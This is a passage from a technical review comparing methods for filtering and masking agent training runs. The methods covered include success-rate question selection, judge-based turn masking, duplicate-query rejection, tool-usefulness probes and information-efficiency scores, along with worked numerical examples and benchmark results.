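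Dropping the never-solved tasks would thus have removed mostly faulty ones from that pool. The same may not be true of web search questions. *SAGE* (2026) examined questions on which a search agent's answer disagreed with the recorded one. About 20 percent of the disagreements came from errors in writing the question, 7 percent from ambiguity, and the remaining nearly three-quarters from failures by the agent. Many of the questions the agent failed were probably sound but too hard for it.

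A recorded answer can also be wrong. *Iris* cites a BrowseComp-ZH question about *Game of Thrones* whose official answer is Lannister, although the events of the series support Bolton. An agent that answered Bolton every time would have a success rate of zero.

Mixed results are also ambiguous. If a question has two defensible answers, an agent that alternates between them will appear to succeed half the time. *SearchArt* drops user-style questions when repeated attempts give inconsistent answers, which would remove the questions that the KwaiKAT team keeps. That rule may suit questions without a trusted answer, but it also discards hard questions that an agent sometimes gets wrong.

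Iris's developers check separately that each question can be solved. They keep a question only if a reference model fails it without tools or evidence, then answers it correctly when given the network of facts used to write it. This removes many questions with missing evidence or a wrong answer. But the model receives the evidence directly, so the check doesn't show whether a search engine could find that evidence or whether an answer outside the network also fits the clues.

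A low success rate also doesn't show that a question needs a long search, since it may need only one lookup and a difficult calculation. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) therefore examines how agents reach the answer, including how late it first appears and how widely the evidence is spread, and designs questions without easy shortcuts, such as a single clue that identifies the answer. In the comparison in *Iris*, its 30-billion-parameter agent scored 55.9 percent on BrowseComp, against 46.0 for OpenSeeker-v2, which is the same size. Both were trained only with SFT. The two agents differ in their questions and much else, but the result makes it less likely that call count is the best available guide to difficulty.

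### Masking wasteful turns

Choosing better questions doesn't remove padding from the runs on them. *Iris* discards a run entirely if the loop checks described earlier find a problem. For subtler waste, such as a reworded search for a known fact, it uses a language model judge to label each turn "keep" or "mask". A masked turn stays in the history that the student reads, but the student isn't trained to reproduce it. To develop the labelling criteria, *Iris* had the judge criticise a sample of runs freely, then combined the recurring faults into a rubric. Because a turn that looks wasteful may be legitimate exploration, *Iris* masks at most 10 percent of the turns in any run.

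The cap protects exploration but leaves most of the padding in a badly padded run. In the earlier worked example, the padded run on an easy question has 12 turns, consisting of 11 calls and a final answer. The cap allows only one turn to be masked, so seven of the eight needless calls still count in training.

Masking also can't add an example of stopping earlier. Suppose the teacher has enough evidence after its third call but makes a fourth. Masking the fourth call keeps the student from being trained to make it, but doesn't train the student to answer at that point, because the teacher didn't answer there. The student learns to stop only from the end of the run, after all the needless calls.

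The judge receives the correct answer, so it may mark a sensible dead end as wasteful, much as the audits did. It also receives only a fixed number of surrounding turns, so it may miss a search that repeats one from much earlier. Iris's developers report no comparison of training with and without masking.

*SWE-Lego* (2026) does report a gain of more than 2 points from masking, but it masks coding errors instead of padding. Its software finds error messages in the terminal output and masks the agent turns that caused them, except where the agent was running tests or reproducing a bug. Each mistake stays in the student's context, and the student trains on the correction. This method needs no judge and little hindsight, but it would not help with redundant searches, which produce no error message.

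### Rejecting runs with duplicate queries

The KwaiKAT team is stricter and rejects any run that contains a duplicate query or a failed tool call. This simple rule removes runs that reach a high call count by repeating queries, the crudest way to do so. It also favours short runs, because a single slip excludes a long search that is otherwise excellent. If each call has a 1 percent chance of being a duplicate, a run of 5 calls passes 95 percent of the time, while a run of 60 calls passes only 55 percent of the time.

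Rejecting failed calls also removes examples of recovery. A web page may fail to load through no fault of the agent, and the student needs to learn to retry or look elsewhere. *G-ReAct* (2026) instead removes consecutive duplicate queries, among other invalid content. This narrower rule does not cover queries that the agent repeats later, which may be reasonable returns to an old lead. The KwaiKAT team presents its rules without testing their separate effects.

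### Testing whether the tool results helped

*OpenVisTool* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-step procedure to check whether a run's tool results would help another model. The agents answer questions about images, using tools that crop, measure or enhance the images.

1. A probe model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempts each question four times without tools. The question stays if the probe succeeds at most twice.
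2. A stronger teacher answers the question with tools. Xiang and colleagues discard wrong answers and runs with failed calls.
3. The probe attempts the question four more times, now with the teacher's tool calls and their results, but without the teacher's reasoning or answer. The run stays if the probe's success rate rises by at least 0.1.

The paper also gives the threshold as 0.25. With four attempts, the two rules are equivalent, because the smallest possible rise is one extra success, or 0.25.

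In one rejected run, the teacher correctly read 85 percent from a chart, but it had estimated the figure before any tool returned useful evidence. One of its tools then drew a guide line on the wrong row. With these tool results, the probe's success rate fell from 50 to 25 percent. A correctness check would have kept this run, and so would a minimum-call filter if the run had enough calls.

Xiang and colleagues trained versions of the same 9-billion-parameter model with equal training budgets. The version trained on both correctness and usefulness averaged 45.8, 1.7 points more than the version trained on correctness alone and 3.4 points more than the one trained on usefulness alone. The benchmark has only 559 items, so the smaller gap could be chance. Using both criteria also did better in a second test. The original probe scored 33.3 without tools, 42.1 with the tool results gathered by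 the model trained on correctness alone, and 44.5 with those gathered by the model trained on both criteria.

With only four attempts, the usefulness test is noisy. Suppose the probe answers a question correctly a quarter of the time and the tool results make no difference. Among questions that pass the first step, about 36 percent of these useless runs would pass the third step by chance. Requiring two extra successes would cut that to about 11 percent, but would also reject more useful runs.

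For search agents, a greater weakness is that the test judges all the results together. A run with three necessary calls and eight unnecessary ones should pass, because it still contains the three useful results. The test would remove runs in which the teacher answered from memory while making irrelevant searches, but it would miss much of the padding in other runs. Removing calls one at a time and rerunning the probe each time would detect more of it, but would take much more compute.

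### Measuring the information gained per step

Tao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *WebLeaper*, measure gains within a run. They build questions from Wikipedia tables so that each requires many known entities, such as the authors who have won two particular prizes. If R is the set of n required entities, O is the set the agent found, and T is the number of steps, then

ISR = |R ∩ O| / n

ISE = n / T

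The information-seeking rate (ISR) measures completeness, and the information-seeking efficiency (ISE) measures entities per step. For ISE, Tao and colleagues count only the entities found by opening pages, because those in search excerpts are less reliable. They keep runs with an ISR above 0.3 and an ISE above 0.1 (more than one entity per ten steps).

Unlike a fixed maximum, this threshold allows more steps when a question requires more entities, but it is lenient. If each necessary call in the worked example finds one entity, the padded easy run has an ISE of 3/11, or 0.27, and the padded hard run has 12/20, or 0.60. Both pass easily. On a BrowseComp question with three entities to identify, a run of 40 steps would fail at 0.075, even if every step was reasonable. Tao and colleagues prove that the measure becomes more stable as the number of required entities grows, so it suits questions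 with many entities much better than questions with one obscure answer.

Using both thresholds gave better results on GAIA and BrowseComp than using either alone. On WideSearch, which asks agents to collect many items, the three versions performed about equally. Tao and colleagues did not include an unfiltered version in this comparison.

Their more informative tests compared different types of questions. They added runs on each type to the same 5,000 runs from WebSailor-V2 and applied the same two thresholds to the added runs.

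| Added training data | Average over five benchmarks | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 67.7 |
| 5,000 more WebSailor-V2 runs | 45.2 | 66.0 |
| Questions from one table | 36.4 | 40.8 |
| Questions that combine tables | 47.3 | 69.9 |
| Combined tables, with a disguised starting point | 48.4 | 67.0 |

Questions from a single table lowered the average by almost 8 points, even though the runs met the efficiency standard. Tao and colleagues attribute the drop to how few sources an agent needed to answer these questions. Filtering runs for efficiency evidently does not make up for questions that are too easy.

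### Scoring how an agent tests its candidates

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, score search behaviour without needing a list of required entities. A language model marks whether each query investigates something specific, such as a candidate answer, or remains a broad search for clues. It also assigns each query to a search direction. With N queries that form T consecutive blocks, each following one direction, the scores are

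CIR = (queries about something specific) / N

SSR = (T − 1) / N

The candidate-targeted investment rate (CIR) measures how much of the search tests specific candidates, and the search-direction switch rate (SSR) measures how often the agent changes course. On BrowseComp, runs with a high CIR and a high SSR succeeded most often. The success rate was only 25 percent for runs with a high CIR and low SSR, where agents tended to settle on a candidate too early, and 26 percent for runs with a low CIR and high SSR.

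Zhou and colleagues combined the scores as Q = 0.2 SSR + 0.8 CIR to choose training data. They ranked 80,000 runs by Q and trained Qwen3-32B on either the top 10,000 or the whole set. On BC-small, a subset of BrowseComp, the model trained on the top 10,000 did as well as or slightly better than the model trained on all 80,000. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that doesn't require search, it scored 43.3 percent, compared with 26.7 percent for the model trained on the whole set.

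This is promising for one-eighth of the data, but Zhou and colleagues did not train a student on 10,000 randomly chosen runs for comparison. The mathematics result could simply reflect less training on search, which would leave more of the original model's skills intact. Judging by the published scores, BC-small also has only about 60 questions, which would give each score a standard error of about 6 points.

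The weights create another problem, which three invented runs illustrate.

| Run | CIR | SSR | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 broad queries, 4 on candidate A, 4 on candidate B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| The same, plus 4 redundant queries on B | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 10 queries on candidate A | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |

Padding raises the score if the extra queries name a candidate. A run that never considers an alternative scores highest, although Zhou and colleagues associate this pattern with failure. They chose the weights without tuning them. Multiplying the two scores would avoid rewarding a run that never changes direction.

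### Combining a question filter with an economical run

A developer can select questions by success rate and then keep an efficient correct run for each. SlimSearcher does this, and so does *Iris* between rounds of reinforcement learning. *Iris* selects questions that the current model solves in at most half its attempts, so the selection shifts towards harder questions as the model improves.

In the worked example, 70 of every 100 questions are easy and need 3 calls, 30 are hard and need 12, and the teacher pads a fifth of its runs with 8 needless calls. The teacher always answers correctly, so its success rate can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a weaker model attempts each question eight times, with a 95 percent chance of success on an easy question and 50 percent on a hard one. The teacher then provides four runs per question.

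| Rule | Easy runs kept | Hard runs kept | Padded share | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run with at least 6 calls | 56 | 120 | 45% | 12.8 |
| 1 to 7 successes, then the shortest run | 24 | 30 | Under 1% | 8.0 |
| 1 to 7 successes, then the shortest run with at least 6 calls | 14 | 30 | 32% | 11.7 |
| 1 to 4 successes, then the shortest run with at least 6 calls | 0 | 19 | Under 1% | 12.0 |

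The second rule lets in 24 easy questions because the weaker model happened to fail each at least once in eight attempts. These questions do little harm, since nearly all their runs have three calls and the student can learn from them when to stop early. Adding a minimum of six calls brings the padding back, because the shortest run that meets it on an easy question is always padded, and a set of four runs includes such a run 59 percent of the time. The stricter limit on success, which Iris uses, prevents this by excluding almost all the easy questions, but it also excludes about a third of the hard ones.

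The drawback is a much smaller training set. The last rule keeps about a tenth as many total calls as the 6-call minimum, so a developer would need roughly ten times as many questions to get the same number of calls.

The example again assumes that the extra calls are needless. Song and colleagues found evidence for and against this assumption during reinforcement learning. Early on, about 20 percent of their agent's attempts reached a limit before it submitted a solution, but 24.3 percent of those had already fixed the problem, so some of the testing had clearly gone on too long. However, the finished agent averaged 111 turns and solved 61.4 percent of tasks, compared with 94 turns and 57.8 percent after SFT. It ran more commands and made more edits, so at least part of the longer work probably helped.

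Masking wrong turns can keep examples of recovery that choosing the shortest run would remove. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) trains an agent to find evidence in long videos, using runs that contain deliberate wrong turns. The agent sees each wrong turn but trains only on the correct moves, including the move back. A search developer could treat dead ends the same way, although wrong turns are much easier to identify when the developer has planted them.

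### What the filters were tested against

None of the comparisons above used a plain minimum-call filter as the baseline.

| Method | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-result issues, Song and colleagues | Random correct runs | 3.6 points higher |
| Question and duplicate filters, *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* | None given with the method | |
| Turn masking and combined selection, *Iris* | None | |
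| Error masking, *SWE-Lego* | Training without masking | Over 2 points higher |
| Correctness and usefulness, Xiang and colleagues | Correctness alone | 1.7 points higher |
| Best 10,000 runs, Zhou and colleagues | All 80,000 runs | Similar on search, 16.6 points higher on mathematics |
| ISR and ISE, Tao and colleagues | Either measure alone | Best on two of three benchmarks |

OpenThoughts-Agent comes closest, because it tested both a task filter and a five-turn minimum on coding agents, but in separate sets of experiments.
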